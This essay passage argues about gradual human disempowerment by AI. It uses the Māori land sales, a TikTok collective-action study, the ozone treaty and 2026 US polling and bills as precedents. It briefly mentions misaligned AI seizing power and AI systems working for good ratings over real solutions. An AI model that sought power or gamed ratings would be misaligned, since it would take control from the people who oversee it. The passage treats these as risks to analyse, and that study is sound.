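New Zealand is Clarke's closest parallel. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Each tribe gained by selling land for guns and metal tools, and a tribe without guns was in serious danger from its neighbours, but the sales left the tribes as a whole worse off. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

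For a time it was reasonable to think the arrangement between the Māori and the settlers was good. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made the Māori richer, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the settlers were strong enough, they broke agreements about land, passed a law in 1863 that let them confiscate it, and fought the tribes that resisted.

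The Māori noticed and organised. In 1858 several tribes chose a king to unite them and stop the land sales. Settlers already slightly outnumbered Māori in that year's census, and in 1863 British troops invaded the king's territory. The first four steps had worked, and many people took the fifth, but too late to keep control of the country.

The parallel isn't perfect. Diseases that Europeans brought had killed many Māori, so life had visibly got worse long before 1858. The settlers also had an empire behind them from the beginning and goals of their own, whereas people build AI systems and can in principle choose the systems' goals.

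Rohin Shah liked the comparison. He thought that, of the five routes, dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. That seems right, because the other three, lobbying, rivalry and honest disagreement, have delayed many reforms without making them impossible. Shah also thought that people could still prevent the failure while AI systems were replacing individual workers, but that it would probably be much too late by the time single systems were replacing whole institutions.

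### Users who would rather the platform didn't exist

People can stay stuck in a situation they know they dislike, even without dependency or opposition. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked the students how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform, and used real payments to give them a reason to answer honestly.

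Most studies of this kind measure how much someone would have to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. By that measure, the platforms looked valuable. In the 2023 version of the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But if other students at their university would deactivate too, the average student was willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

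The two answers are consistent. If we set the value of no student using TikTok at zero, being on TikTok with everybody else is worth −$28. Leaving alone costs another $59, so being the only one without it is worth −$87. Each student is therefore right to stay, although on average they would prefer to leave together.

These students had felt the problem and knew its cause, but none of them could fix it alone. The sums are small and the averages include many students who like the platforms, so we shouldn't read too much into them. Still, the same trap could easily form around AI at work. An accountant might prefer that no accountant used AI, yet use it every day because the others do. Getting out takes a law or an agreement, so the fifth step depends on politics even when everyone agrees about the first four.

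### Dealing with problems as they emerge

Davidson is more hopeful in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he compares a gradual loss of influence with a sudden takeover by AI systems or by people using them. People have to prepare for a takeover beforehand, because by the time it is obvious it may be too late to respond. He argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has begun, and will be able to use powerful AI to help them deal with it. If things became so bad that everybody was losing, everybody would also have a very strong reason to fix them. He concludes that much of the work on the gradual problem can wait.

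Davidson also thinks the scenario depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what its users want. The heads of governments and AI companies don't want to lose their power. Honest and very capable AI advisers would warn them if they were about to, and there are few enough of these leaders that they could probably agree on what to do. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power among a few people.

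This scenario requires AI that is moderately misaligned. If it were badly misaligned, it might seize power, which is the more familiar danger. If it were only slightly misaligned, people could set millions of copies to work on fixing the misalignment, and each improvement would make the next easier. Davidson therefore suspects that moderate misalignment won't last. He allows that it might, for instance if AI systems work to get good ratings rather than to solve the problem, or if the problem gets harder as AI gets more capable.

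Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. Most people would call an AI aligned if it did what its developer wanted and settled conflicts between those wants in a way that wasn't terrible. He thinks people could still lose their influence if every AI were like that, because a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, and the officials nominally in charge might end up approving whatever the institution needed.

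Davidson's point about incentives also has a problem, because people have the strongest reason to act when they are close to losing everything, which is also when they have the least power left. The timing is even worse in relative disempowerment, because people have little personal reason to change course while they are getting richer and could easily do so. Davidson allows for this in the story he constructed to test his own view, in which the leaders aren't going to die and lose only a distant future that many of them have stopped caring about.

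In the same story, countries want to cooperate, but one country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting how it was trained. The second country refuses because it can't be sure that the inspecting AI won't pass on its secrets. Davidson still thought coordination was more likely than not to succeed, and few countries lead in AI. His argument is strongest for harms that build up visibly over years, when honest AI is available to explain them.

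### Saving the ozone layer

People have acted in time on a danger they could not feel. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could drift up and destroy the layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any damage.

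In May 1985, three British scientists reported a sharp fall in ozone over their Antarctic station. Their records, which went back to 1957, showed that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. A NASA satellite had measured the same fall, but its data-processing software had flagged such low readings as probable errors. The public's first clear warning therefore came from independent measurements on the ground.

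Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty originally required countries to cut CFC production by half. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. But the ozone layer is recovering, and the treaty prevented much more damage.

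Ozone depletion is a much better precedent for the detection objection than thalidomide, because nobody had to suffer first. Chemists predicted the harm, measurements confirmed it, and governments acted before most people could have noticed anything. If people can respond that early to ozone depletion, they don't have to wait for their living standards to fall before they notice a loss of influence to AI.

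They also overcame some of the obstacles that Clarke describes. CFC makers lobbied against limits for years and stressed how uncertain the science was. The treaty dealt with the collective action problem by restricting trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes instead.

But the CFC case lacked the two routes that Shah considers most important. The world could manage without CFCs at a modest cost, and a gas can't resist a ban. Replacing a refrigerant is also much simpler than replacing the systems that run a hospital, a police force and a tax office at once.

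### Public concern about AI in 2026

Americans already worry about AI, which gives some idea of how quickly worry leads to action. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Most (86%) wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

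People in both parties worry about AI, whereas crime mainly worries whichever party is out of power. In Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The concern is also growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% want less.

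*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the main AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

The national government's response that autumn was weak. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), by mid-September President Trump had called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its lead over China.

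Johnson's advice does not account for the collective action problem. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, much as a student who quits TikTok alone misses out on what everyone else is doing. His point about China describes the same problem between countries, and this problem is why Clarke and Christiano expect restraint to fail.

Members of both parties had written bills by then. One would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but it lost support among safety advocates because it would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Another would set up government testing of advanced AI, and a third would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. None had enough support to pass. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only step Congress might plausibly take before the November elections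 was a weak measure on electricity costs.

Democrats won both chambers in the elections and will take over in January 2027, which somewhat changes the prospects for AI legislation. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, citing a New York Times report, writes that committees are also competing over who should lead.

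A few months is too short a time to fairly call this a failure. These people are mostly worried about what AI might do later, and Navigator Research found that they still rank it below inflation and the economy. Voters also have no obvious way to act on their concern. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so a politician who ignores the issue may lose few votes.

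Even the ozone treaty, which was a success, came 13 years after the first scientific warning. If Congress took as long, counting only from the warnings of September 2026, it would act in 2039. By then AI could well be running whole institutions, and Shah thinks it would be too late to act at that stage.
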